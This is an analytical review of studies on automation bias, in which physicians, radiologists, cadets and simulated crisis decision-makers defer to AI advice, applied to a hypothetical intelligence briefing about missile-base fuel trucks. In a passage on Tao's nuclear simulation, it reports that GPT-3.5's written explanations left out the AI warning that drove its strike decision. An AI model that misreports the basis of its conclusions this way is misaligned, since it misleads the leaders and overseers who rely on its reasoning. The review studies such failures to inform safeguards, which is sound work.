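The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. For each case, they could consult a suggestion from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) or rely on their usual reference sources. Half the physicians got the model's own suggestions, while the other half got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians then graded the answers without knowing which group had written them.

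| | Unaltered suggestions | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points, far too large to be due to chance. The averages also understate the effect of the errors, because half the cases in the second group had no planted error. If those physicians did as well as the others on the sound cases, they must have averaged about 62% on the faulty ones on both measures. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the drop may have been steeper among those who read the errors.

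The comparison group had good suggestions from ChatGPT, so the gap between the groups combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. The design therefore doesn't quite support the trial's attribution of the whole gap to automation bias. Suppose physicians working alone would have chosen the right diagnosis in 75% of these cases. Good suggestions would then have raised that to about 90%, and faulty ones would have lowered it to about 62%. Only the fall from 75% to 62% would be harm done by the errors. A group without ChatGPT would have shown how accurate physicians actually were on their own. The trial also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped.

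Still, these physicians had been trained to evaluate AI output, spent an average of more than 12 minutes on each case, and were free to ignore the AI's advice. There is no obvious reason to expect an analyst with similar training and a briefing due in an hour to do better.

### Radiologists and a bare category

Wrong advice can mislead a specialist even when it comes without prose. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard grade for what a mammogram shows. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were all right, to give the supposed product credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

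| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference, but even the most experienced group misgraded more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. They could see the images themselves, as an analyst can see the photographs of the fuel trucks, and the suggestions came with no reasons. Some of these mammograms may have been hard to grade anyway, and the table compares right advice with wrong advice, so it has the same weakness as the ChatGPT trial.

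The drop in the mammogram experiment, where the advice was a bare category, suggests that replacing a model's paragraphs with scores would not solve the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but says the studies it found did not test this directly. The drop was larger in the mammogram experiment than in the ChatGPT trial, but the tasks, errors and doctors were all different, so the comparison doesn't show that bare categories are more persuasive than prose.

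### Experience, and who speaks first

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to comparing formats. It tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians with an AI system for diagnosing skin conditions. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, the system gave a prediction with its confidence alone, similar images, a heat map of the relevant parts of the picture, or a plain-language explanation by a language model. The first is close to what an older decision aid would give, and the last is a prose assessment.

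*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that the physicians' accuracy held steady when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation, while lay people's fell by about 21%. Medical students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than experienced doctors did. Xu attributes this to experts' ability to compare the machine's reasons with what they already know. People with less experience may treat those reasons as part of the evidence.

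The physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own, especially when a language model's explanation came first. This is the best sign so far that prose can draw extra deference from professionals, although Columbia DBMI gives no figures for the effect. It may be consistent with the finding that their accuracy held up, because an average over both orders could hide a loss in one of them. Leaders usually read the key judgments before hearing the evidence behind them, so having them form a view before they see the advice is an obvious safeguard to try.

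It is less clear whether a leader resembles the experienced doctor or the student. A primary care physician sees many rashes and often learns how they turned out. A president may have decades of political experience and still face a possible missile strike for the first time, with no similar case to compare the explanation to. The experience also has to be in the right subject. A former general might spot a mistake about how missile units refuel but miss one about a foreign leader's domestic problems.

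Deference is not always a mistake. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), which reviews several of these medical studies, treats deference as a response that varies with the user and the task. It holds that whether deference is appropriate depends on the quality of the recommendation and the user's grounds for accepting it. Few models can have a track record of judging an adversary's intentions that would give a leader such grounds.

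### When reasons helped specialists

The strongest evidence in favour of prose comes from radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 20 real cases each to 101 American radiologists, who had an average of almost 14 years' medical experience. Each case had a short description and at least one scan, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice, including any mistakes, in one of three formats.

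| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the group without AI |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (p = .15) |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked and explained | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (p = .45) |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (p = .001) |

Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning also did 7.2 points better than those who got the diagnosis with little explanation (p = .04). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped the radiologists find and correct the model's errors. But some of the gain could have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it did not. When the researchers adjusted for differences between the radiologists, such as experience and familiarity with medical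 AI, the advantage over the short version was about the same size but no longer clearly distinguishable from chance (p = .08).

The ranked list helped surprisingly little, although it looks the most like good intelligence practice because it includes alternatives and the reasons each is less likely. In the fuel-truck case, it would be a paragraph that ranks a strike, an exercise and a bluff. The format may have done poorly because the model's first choice was wrong more often in it. The correct diagnosis was somewhere on the list in 80% of cases, but a radiologist still had to pick it out. A leader who reads five explanations of an adversary's actions has the same problem, with less knowledge for choosing between them.

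The radiologists could also check the reasoning against the scan, and the students could check explanations against the LSAT questions, but a leader has nothing similar for checking a claim about what an adversary fears.

All of these tests used written or stored cases, and the doctors knew that no patient would suffer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no sign that doctors simply copied what a chatbot had written. Researchers did hardly better than guessing when they tried to tell which notes came from physicians who had the chatbot's help, and they found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests ordered or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence about deference, because a chatbot that usually agreed with good doctors could influence many decisions without making the notes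 look different. The comparison also didn't involve planted errors, so it can't show what the physicians would have done with wrong advice.

### Cadets, civilians and enemy aircraft

Military experiments have used much simpler advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a survey in which 9,000 adults in nine countries used details such as the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their first answer.

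People's willingness to change their answer on an AI's advice first rose with their knowledge of AI, then fell. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience in one index. In their model, the chance of switching was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, 25% at the peak and 16% at the top. They compare this to a well-known pattern in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident. A leader who has used a chatbot for a few months might therefore be more easily swayed than one who has never tried it.

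The differences are modest, and few people are at the top of the scale, since only 25 participants answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly. Switching is also not always overreliance, because someone who switches to follow correct advice has corrected a mistake.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They then looked at the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

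| | Cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of those rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice when they received it | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after right advice, as a share of those rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

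The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often, and that may understate how well they resisted it. With only two possible answers, wrong advice can mislead only people whose first answer was right, and the practice scores suggest that more of the cadets answered correctly at first.

Kahn and colleagues read the last row as *algorithm aversion*, the rejection of good machine advice, and conclude that it was equally common in both groups and far more common than automation bias. Their totals make this doubtful. Four of the nine versions of a round had AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each should have produced about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The table has 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would count as having rejected good advice. It is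 therefore unclear how often the cadets refused a useful correction.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" as when they described it as "still undergoing testing" (8.5% against 4.6%). Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-placed confidence. In real life it often would be, but in this experiment the label was unrelated to accuracy, because the computer chose right and wrong advice at random in both cases. An officer who gives extra weight to a "validated assessment" without asking who validated it would likewise be responding to a label.

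Training may explain the cadets' advantage, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the experiment can't establish that. West Point selects its students, the civilians took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT was in common use, and the cadets were better at recognising the aircraft from the start. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. Cadets in their early twenties are also very different from a commander or a president. The advice they received was only a label, friend or enemy, with no explanation.

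### A simulated nuclear warning

In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer warning of American missiles was false. *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao's summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes an experiment that put 113 people in a similar position. They read about five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators, and had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first.

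Some participants had only the indicators. Others also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, although Tao had written the outputs. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. The AI did well in all four crises for one group, but gave another group an absurdly high risk estimate in one of them. In the fifth crisis, the indicators didn't look especially dangerous, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

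| Group | Launched a first strike in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% |

Among the 113 participants, these percentages correspond to 3 of 34, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44. The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to about eight people. Most participants (68%) reported no significant relevant expertise. Tao also had no group with a human adviser, so people might have followed a confident general just as readily.

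The experiment shows that a bare figure and a recommendation can move some people towards a catastrophic decision, even when the evidence they can read points the other way. It is not evidence about the effect of prose. It is also unclear whether the figure or the recommendation influenced them. Tao estimates that participants tended to launch once they put the risk above about 61%, and anyone who adopted the AI's figure of 67% would have been past that point.

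Whether it was unreasonable to listen to the machine depends on how good it was. Take a participant who reads the indicators as a 10% chance of attack, or odds of 1 to 9. If the AI's warning is right 80% of the time, whether or not an attack is coming, it multiplies the odds by 4. If it is right 95% of the time, it multiplies them by 19:

> AI right 80% of the time: 1/9 × 4 = 0.44, or about 31%
>
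> AI right 95% of the time: 1/9 × 19 = 2.1, or about 68%

The first participant should not launch at a threshold of 61%, and the second would be above it. They can't tell from four good results which machine they have, because a machine that is right 80% of the time gets four in a row about 41% of the time. The calculation also gives the AI's warning too much weight, because it treats the warning as new evidence. Participants knew that the AI had used only the 25 indicators they could see themselves, so at best it could have interpreted those indicators better than they did.

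Seeing the machine fail once beforehand seemed to remove the effect completely. Tao treats this as a successful way to train people, and it may be. But the final crisis tested only a false warning, so the experiment could not show whether people had learned healthy doubt or would now ignore everything the machine said, including true warnings.

Tao also ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long outdated, through the same crises as participants. GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs with the reliable AI's advice and in none without it. In five of those nine, its written explanation left out the AI's warning and described the indicators themselves as dangerous. A newer model may disclose such advice more often. Still, if a model drafts an assessment from material that includes another system's score, it could present a conclusion influenced by that score as a reading of the evidence, and a leader would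 count the other system's judgment twice.

### Less time to decide

None of these experiments isolates time pressure. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds both cut the time from ten seconds to seven and hid more of the aircraft. Tao gave everyone the same time limit. To measure the effect of time pressure, researchers would have to give comparable people the same advice and evidence but different deadlines.

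Accidents show that haste can lead people to trust a machine too much or too little. Horowitz and Kahn attribute two Patriot missile accidents in 2003, which killed three people, partly to failures in the system's automatic tracking and identification and partly to a practice of leaving it on its automated settings. Kahn and colleagues cite the opposite case, in which the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A rule to trust the machine less would have been wrong in that case.

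People may also respond to an AI by slowing down. In a simulated Taiwan crisis that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace hosted in 2024, participants delayed their decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. This is some evidence against the fear that people in a crisis accept whatever an AI tells them. It also suggests that an AI's prose can slow decisions by giving people reasoning to examine. The delay is useful if it turns up a mistake, but it is dangerous if aircraft are still on the runway when missiles arrive. A game with invented consequences can't settle how a real cabinet would weigh the chance of catching a mistake against the danger of acting too late.

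A deadline probably does more harm when there is more to check. Suppose a briefing contains 12 factual claims, one of them false, and the leader's staff have time to check three at random. They have a 25% chance of checking the false one. If a chatbot has made 37 claims, the average for models in the debating experiments, and one is false, the chance falls to 8%. With time for nine checks, the chances are 75% and 24%. Good analysts would first check the claim on which the conclusion depends, instead of choosing at random. But that claim is harder to find in a longer text, where a false detail about the 72-hour deadline may look no more important than a true one about the number of trucks.

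A bare score gives staff nothing of this kind to check, so the better format in a short crisis may depend on whether they tested the classifier beforehand. If they did and know its record, they have little to check on the day, whereas they would need to check every new paragraph from a language model.

Tao gives reasons why deference in a real nuclear crisis could be weaker or stronger than in the experiment. People may take far more care when lives are at stake, and senior officials may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But officials would also face more stress and more complicated data, and might have years of good experience with a system instead of four rounds. The radiologists' accuracy dropped sharply after only ten correct suggestions, whereas an early-warning officer might see thousands of correct readings before the first serious error.

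### Vivid futures and "synthetic foresight"

A second worry about generative systems in a crisis is that leaders will mistake imagined futures for forecasts, which is largely a separate problem from whether a given claim is right. Strategists distinguish a *forecast*, which estimates how likely something is, from *foresight*, which describes what could happen so that people can prepare. Nobody expects a war game about a nuclear exchange to give its probability. *Synthetic foresight* is foresight that a generative system produces, in text or pictures. A model asked how the fuel-truck crisis might unfold could write a detailed, hour-by-hour account of the strike, with nothing in the prose to mark it as one possibility among hundreds.

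The argument has three parts. Staff who keep reading about an unlikely nuclear escalation may start planning around it. A system required to assess an adversary's intent may interpret an ambiguous act as hostile and miss, for example, that a retaliation was deliberately limited to avoid deaths. Two rivals with such systems may keep reacting to each other until the imagined crisis becomes real.

The conjunction fallacy and the effect of repetition on belief make the first two parts plausible. The third part requires only that a leader forget the adversary is reacting, so it could hold even if good writing sways no one.

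Suppose a leader puts the chance of an attack at 35% and moves aircraft away from forward bases as a precaution. The next day the adversary disperses its missiles. If the leader had done nothing, an adversary planning to attack might have dispersed its missiles 60% of the time, and one with no such plan only 10% of the time, so the dispersal would have multiplied the odds of an attack by 6. But almost any adversary might disperse its missiles after seeing the aircraft move, perhaps 95% of those planning an attack and 90% of the others, so the dispersal multiplies the odds by less than 1.06.

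> leader who forgets the aircraft: 0.54 × 6 = 3.2, or about 76%
>
> leader who remembers them: 0.54 × 1.06 = 0.57, or about 36%

The same observation either more than doubles the estimate or hardly changes it. A classifier that takes in the dispersed missiles but has no input for the leader's own moves would wrongly more than double the estimate and report the result as a precise number. A language model could at least take a sentence about the aircraft as input, but it might not draw the right conclusion, and it could also write a persuasive account of why the dispersal proves hostile intent.

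So the danger extends beyond prose. The fictional crises that illustrate synthetic foresight, set in the Taiwan Strait and South Asia, are driven by percentages that rise with each move and by animated displays. They show how such a loop could run, but they are not evidence that officials would behave this way, because their author, who wrote them with help from language models, decided what everyone would do.

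Holmes and Wheeler are more hopeful, arguing that an AI's unemotional analysis can help leaders in a nuclear confrontation see the situation as the adversary sees it, and so leave more room for restraint. A leader who is angry or frightened may never consider how moving the aircraft would look to the other side. A language model can explain this in a few sentences and list ways for both sides to back down, whereas a score of 0.35 provides neither.

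The two views may describe different requests. A leader who asks "What will they do next?" invites an account of an attack, while one who asks "What would we see if this were only an exercise?" invites an account of an exercise. The model may not be equally good at both, because historians and strategists have written much more about how wars start than about crises that came to nothing, so a model trained on their work may have more material for escalation. Instructions or further training might correct for that, and an agency could check by asking the model for both accounts of past crises with known outcomes.

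Holmes and Wheeler's proposal carries its own risk, because a model can invent a reassuring motive as fluently as a threatening one. If the trucks are there for a strike, a calm and sympathetic account of the annual exercise could persuade a leader to leave the aircraft where they are.

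## What reduces undue deference, and what does it cost?

A safeguard can fail by having no effect or by making people reject correct advice from a machine. A study that counts only how often people accept bad advice would make the second failure look like a success. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) therefore calls reliance appropriate only when people both accept good advice and reject bad advice. Marking doubtful passages and making people think before they see the machine's answer have the best experimental support, but both take time and sometimes lead people to reject good advice. Most of the proposed rules for agencies are untested.

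### Marked passages, warnings and links

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), highlighting a model's answers according to its confidence more than doubled participants' accuracy when the model made a mistake. The researchers asked 120 online workers to choose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business. The better car had more cargo space for its length, and participants looked up the measurements by asking GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. One group saw a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. Another group also saw the other measurements in green. The model often got a measurement wrong on the last of the three pairs.

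| Highlighting | Accuracy on the last pair | Queries on the last pair | Rating of the tool's reliability (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Red only | 53% | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Red and green | 58% | 3.6 | 4.0 |

The main drawback was the time it took to ask roughly one more question. On the first two pairs, where the measurements were mostly right, people who saw both colours were slightly slower, while people who saw only red were not detectably slower.

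The experiment was unusually favorable to highlighting because the researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the last pair, so asking again usually fixed the error. A leader who asks again about an adversary's motives may get the same guess in new words. A red mark on "sees the next 72 hours as its best chance to act" could still prompt the leader to ask the briefer where the claim came from. Highlighting also requires the model's internal probabilities, which developers don't always provide. Spatharioti's team used GPT-3 because OpenAI did not provide them for its newer GPT-3.5.

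Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had less success with highlighting. They recruited 400 Americans online to answer two LSAT questions and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Everyone answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made good and bad advice about equally common. One group saw the advice unaltered, and the others saw it with a fixed reminder to verify it, with improbable words highlighted, or with the final answer left out and only the reasoning shown.

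| Advice | LSAT: took helpful advice | LSAT: rejected unhelpful advice | Jars: moved towards helpful advice | Jars: did not move towards unhelpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 91% | 15% |
| With a reminder | 71% | 56% | 91% | 22% |
| With highlighting | 52% | 62% | 93% | 23% |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 63% | 67% | 43% |

Leaving out the final answer clearly made people less likely to follow good advice. In the jar task, they had to do the last calculation themselves, and many didn't. The share who moved towards helpful advice fell by 24 points, while the share who resisted unhelpful advice rose by 28. If both mistakes are equally bad, leaving out the answer is worthwhile only when less than about 54% of the advice would improve on the person's own answer. People in this group also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt, as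 those who saw unaltered advice.

Highlighting helped people reject bad advice on the LSAT, and the drop in their use of good advice there could be due to chance. In the jar task, it made them less likely to adopt good advice in full (30% with highlighting, 47% without). Highlighting may have worked better in the SUV task because it marked a figure that people could look up again. Bo and colleagues' participants could not ask follow-up questions. Also, an improbable word in an argument may just be unusual and not mark the faulty step.

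Of the three changes, only the reminder significantly improved the balance between using good and bad advice, and only on the LSAT (p = .04). The researchers made many comparisons without adjusting for them, so this improvement could easily be due to chance. None of the changes detectably improved the accuracy of the final answers. The reminder took people hardly any extra time, but the researchers warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes.

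Links to sources lowered agreement with wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' trivia experiment, but in a crisis they help only if somebody has time to open them. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A link should therefore open the photograph of the trucks or the relevant line of the intercept, not a 60-page report. *AI Watchdog* also describes a tool that made its data analysis easier to verify by splitting it into steps and assumptions that users could edit. This offers some indirect support for separating evidence from inference in a briefing, although nobody seems to have tested that with intelligence assessments.

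### A judgment before the model's

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think before they accept an answer, such as a checklist or a requirement to rule out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps on 199 online participants, before chatbots were common. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them.

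| When the AI was wrong | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing step | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |

The forcing steps prevented some overreliance, but people who went through them still did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI. The three steps had similar effects, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a short wait.

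Across all meals, people chose correctly about as often with a forcing step (57%) as without one (56%), which implies that the forcing steps also led people to reject some good advice. If three-quarters of the AI's suggestions were right, people with a forcing step must have chosen correctly on about 67% of the meals the AI got right, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. The 19-point gain when the AI is wrong and the 5-point loss when it is right would cancel out at an AI accuracy of about 79%. This is a rough estimate from rounded averages, but it suggests that forcing steps suit judgments of an adversary's intentions better than routine translation, where a model is probably right much more often.

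The steps also worked less well for people who don't enjoy demanding thinking. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy such thinking. Among the others it rose only from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. In another experiment cited in *AI Watchdog*, three forcing steps did not reduce bias among 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* notes that some studies found forcing steps could make automation bias worse, and that physicians can tire of alerts.

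Answering before consulting a language model may reduce accuracy when the model's advice is good. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American physicians diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4. Some consulted it from the start, and others wrote their own answers first. Their overall scores were 85% and 82% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. But physicians who consulted the model from the start scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (p = .026). The researchers planted no errors, and the model alone scored at least as well as the physicians who used it, so the trial could not measure how much answering first protects against bad advice.

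Answering first added an average of 57 seconds to cases that took over ten minutes. This difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded physicians who hadn't followed the instructions.

Physicians who answered before consulting the model then pasted their answers into the chat. The researchers had told the model to analyse each case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't. Everett and colleagues noticed this only after the trial had started, so whether the answers influenced the model needs a proper test. Until then, a leader should write the first judgment on paper and keep it out of the chat. This step is meant to protect the leader from the model's influence, but the model could simply echo the judgment if it sees it.

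### Neutral questions and a rival account

Asking "What explains these movements?" instead of "Why are they preparing to strike?" takes no extra time and should reduce sycophancy, because wording strongly affected the models that Dubois and colleagues tested. They measured the models' replies but not whether people who asked neutral questions made better decisions.

Asking smaller questions may help too. In an earlier experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, 51 people used a language model to compare two cars, one of which the model tended to get wrong. Of the 30 who asked a single question, 23 got a wrong answer and chose the wrong car. All 11 who asked four or more got accurate replies and chose correctly. Participants chose how many questions to ask, so those who asked more may simply have been more careful. But an analyst can easily ask separately what the photographs show, what the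 recall order states and when the exercise begins, then check each answer.

A rival account gives the leader a reason to doubt the first one. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested something similar with lay people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Each person worked through 30 problems, mostly with a simulated AI, learned the right answer after each one and rated their trust in the AI. Doctors accepted 26% of its misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

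The researchers then had the assistant argue against its own recommendation when trust was high, and for it when trust was low. This reduced wrong decisions about whether to follow the AI by up to 38%. Forced pauses also reduced overreliance, but they did not stop people from rejecting good advice. The 38% figure is the best result from several tests with only 20 to 30 people in each group. The method also depends on people reporting their trust after every problem, because the researchers couldn't infer it accurately enough from behaviour. A briefer who knows a leader trusts the system too much could still begin with the case against its conclusion.

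The rival account has to be serious, since a weak defence story backfired in the mock-jury experiment that Hastie describes. A model can also write a plausible rival to almost any judgment, so the existence of one proves nothing. A rival account becomes useful when someone asks what evidence would be different if it were true. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which questions designed to make users reason about a model's answers helped them spot flawed claims.

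### Why a second model is not an independent check

Checking an assessment with another model takes only seconds, and one trial gives the idea some support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians were also told how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test. For each case, they saw a traffic light and a numeric accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

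In this case, a numerical rating beside the text seems to have helped professionals question it, although the information about ChatGPT's general accuracy may account for part of the gain. The result also averages over sound and faulty advice, so physicians may have rejected some good advice because it was rated poorly. The main difficulty is that researchers had planted the errors, so there was no reason to expect the other models to share them. A model's own errors, however, may come from material that other models also learned from.

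Developers train their models on much of the same public writing. If most of that writing treats fuel trucks at a missile base as a prelude to war, several models could misread an exercise in the same way. Suppose that two models are each right 80% of the time, whether or not an attack is coming. In half of all cases they give the same answer because of what they have in common, and in the rest their errors are independent. The chance that both warn of an attack is then:

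> if an attack is coming: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.72
>
> if no attack is coming: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.12

Two matching warnings therefore multiply the odds of an attack by 6. If the models were fully independent, they would multiply them by 16.

| Cases in which the models share an answer for a common reason | Leader at 35% should move to, after two warnings | First model's errors that the second contradicts |
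|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 80% |
| Half | 76% | 40% |
| All | 68% | None |

In the last row, the second warning adds nothing, because one warning would have moved the leader to 68%. A second model is more useful when it disagrees, because the disagreement shows staff which judgment to examine. An agency could estimate the overlap by giving both models past cases with known outcomes and counting how often they are wrong together. But even models with nothing in common would both be wrong if they relied on the same mistaken agent.

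### Rules for agencies

Debora Pfaff's *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, a research note published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in June 2026, makes five proposals for intelligence agencies. Pfaff teaches at the National Intelligence University but writes in her own name. She reports no tests of the proposals, though some have been partly tested elsewhere.

| Pfaff's proposal | Closest test | What is still unknown |
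|---|---|---|
| Separate AI contributions from human ones and describe the prompts | Greubel and colleagues' investors followed a bank's chatbot despite a warning about the bank's interest | Whether a more specific label helps |
| Require dissent, devil's advocacy and alternative analysis | Srinivasan and Thomason's arguments against the AI's recommendation | Whether this works for judgments with no known answer |
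| Combine several AI models with human judgment | The traffic light based on three models | Whether it catches errors that the models share |
| Train analysts in AI's limits | AI-trained physicians did worse when advice contained errors | How untrained physicians would have done |
| Keep audit logs, validate outputs and review mistakes afterwards | None described here | Whether audits change later judgments |

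Labelling might have mattered most in the case of the Chinese ship, where commanders seem not to have known that a chatbot was involved. A label such as "AI-assisted" would have given them a reason to look more closely, but they still wouldn't have known where to look. Marking the sentence that identified the cargo would have been much more useful. Labels can also lead readers to discount good advice, since readers in *LLM or Human?* trusted abstracts less when they knew that a model had generated them.

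Pfaff wants the prompts recorded partly because AI can affect how analysts frame a problem before they reach any conclusion. A reviewer who sees only the finished text cannot tell that someone began by asking "Why are they preparing to strike?" The prompts would show it. Recording them automatically should take almost no analyst time, though reading them would take longer.

Training has the weakest record of the five, because faulty advice still misled the trained physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Pfaff also warns that working with AI could reduce the exchanges with mentors that build junior analysts' judgment, and a short course would not replace those exchanges.

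Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, address military systems that analyse intelligence, rank targets or suggest courses of action. The Pentagon's main directive on lethal autonomy covers weapons but not these systems. The memo makes four recommendations, which are also proposals rather than tested measures:

- Name one accountable person for each engagement that uses AI to generate targets or recommend lethal force, and have people review every AI-generated target at each stage.
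- Pay for more testing, including under time pressure and in situations that could escalate, and for protection against tampering.
- Buy only systems that resist manipulation and reliably follow their operators' intent. The rules could also require readable reasoning and a statement of any limits on how well people can interpret the system.
- Train operators, commanders and technical staff to recognise how the systems fail.

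Testing under time pressure would fill one of the largest gaps in the evidence. Reviewing every target may be harder, because Rosen and Anderson-Samways themselves say that people struggle to verify these systems' recommendations when time is short. A named officer with an hour to review 200 targets has 18 seconds for each, which is enough to approve a target but rarely enough to check it. Requiring readable reasoning helps only if that reasoning is faithful, and GPT-3.5's explanations in Tao's nuclear simulation sometimes were not.

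### The fuel-truck assessment rewritten

A better version of the invented briefing item uses the same four pieces of evidence and the older aid's estimate:

> An attack is less likely than not. The warning classifier gives a 35% chance that the adversary is preparing one. Satellite photographs show fuel trucks at two missile bases that had none a week ago, and an intercepted order recalls officers from leave. One agent says the leadership fears a strike, but no second source confirms this. We infer that the leadership may want to strike first because it fears being hit, though no report states this intention, gives a date or mentions last week's sanctions. The best rival explanation is the annual exercise, which takes place this week and could explain both the trucks and the recall order. Photographs from last year's exercise would change the judgment, making an attack less likely if the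 same bases had fuel trucks then and more likely if they had none. A language model drafted this text. An analyst recorded an estimate first, then checked every sentence against the reports.

The exercise is now presented as a rival explanation instead of "cover". The 72-hour deadline and the advice to move the aircraft have been removed. That advice belongs in a separate paper that compares the options and how the adversary would interpret each one.

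The most useful addition is probably the line about last year's photographs, because it gives staff something specific to look for. Suppose trucks are four times as likely to appear in those photographs if this is an exercise as they are if it is preparation for an attack. Finding them would cut the estimate from 35% to about 12%.

The new version is about twice as long as the original and much less dramatic. A leader might find it unhelpful, as some participants found a system that said "I'm not sure". The format as a whole is untested. A model could fill in every heading fluently with invented material, so the headings only help if someone checks what is under them. Naming the classifier also matters, because a percentage that the drafting model made up would look just as official.

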